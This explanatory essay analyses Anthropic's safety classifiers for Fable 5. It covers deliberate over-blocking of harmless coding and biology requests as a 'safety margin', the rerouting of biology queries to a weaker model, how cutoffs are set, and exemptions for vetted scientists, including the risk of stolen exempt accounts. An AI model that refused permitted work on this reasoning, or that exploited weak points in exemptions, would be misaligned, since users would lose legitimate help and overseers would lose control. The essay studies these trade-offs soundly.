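Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and says that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The announcement also introduced a new classifier, which blocked a recently reported way around the safeguards in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for that increase, so readers can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

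Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company first blocked almost every biology query because the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, by about 85%. The reduction included questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

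Some of the requests that Anthropic stopped redirecting may have been ones it wanted to catch, so the 85% isn't a reduction in the false-positive rate. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally responded to harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report recall before or after the change. The improvement also came from a new definition of what to block and new training data. Raising the old classifier's cutoff might have removed as many false alarms but would probably have missed more harmful requests.

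Sending a flagged request to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it, so the best cutoff is lower. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the best cutoff on a calibrated score is about 0.1%. If a weaker answer is only a tenth as bad as a refusal, the cutoff falls to about 0.01%, and the operator should flag more requests. That reasoning works for someone asking about a blood test, but a professional biologist who needs the stronger model may find a weaker answer almost as bad as a refusal.

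Anthropic vets such users and relaxes the filter for those it approves. Its 2025 safeguards report says it manually checks an organisation's legitimacy and security before exempting some users from real-time blocking, and a newer programme gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. If vetting makes harmful requests rarer, the base-rate correction supports a higher cutoff for these users. But looser filtering also makes their accounts more valuable to steal. The 2025 report lists abuse of exemptions among the remaining risks, although Anthropic considered it unlikely.
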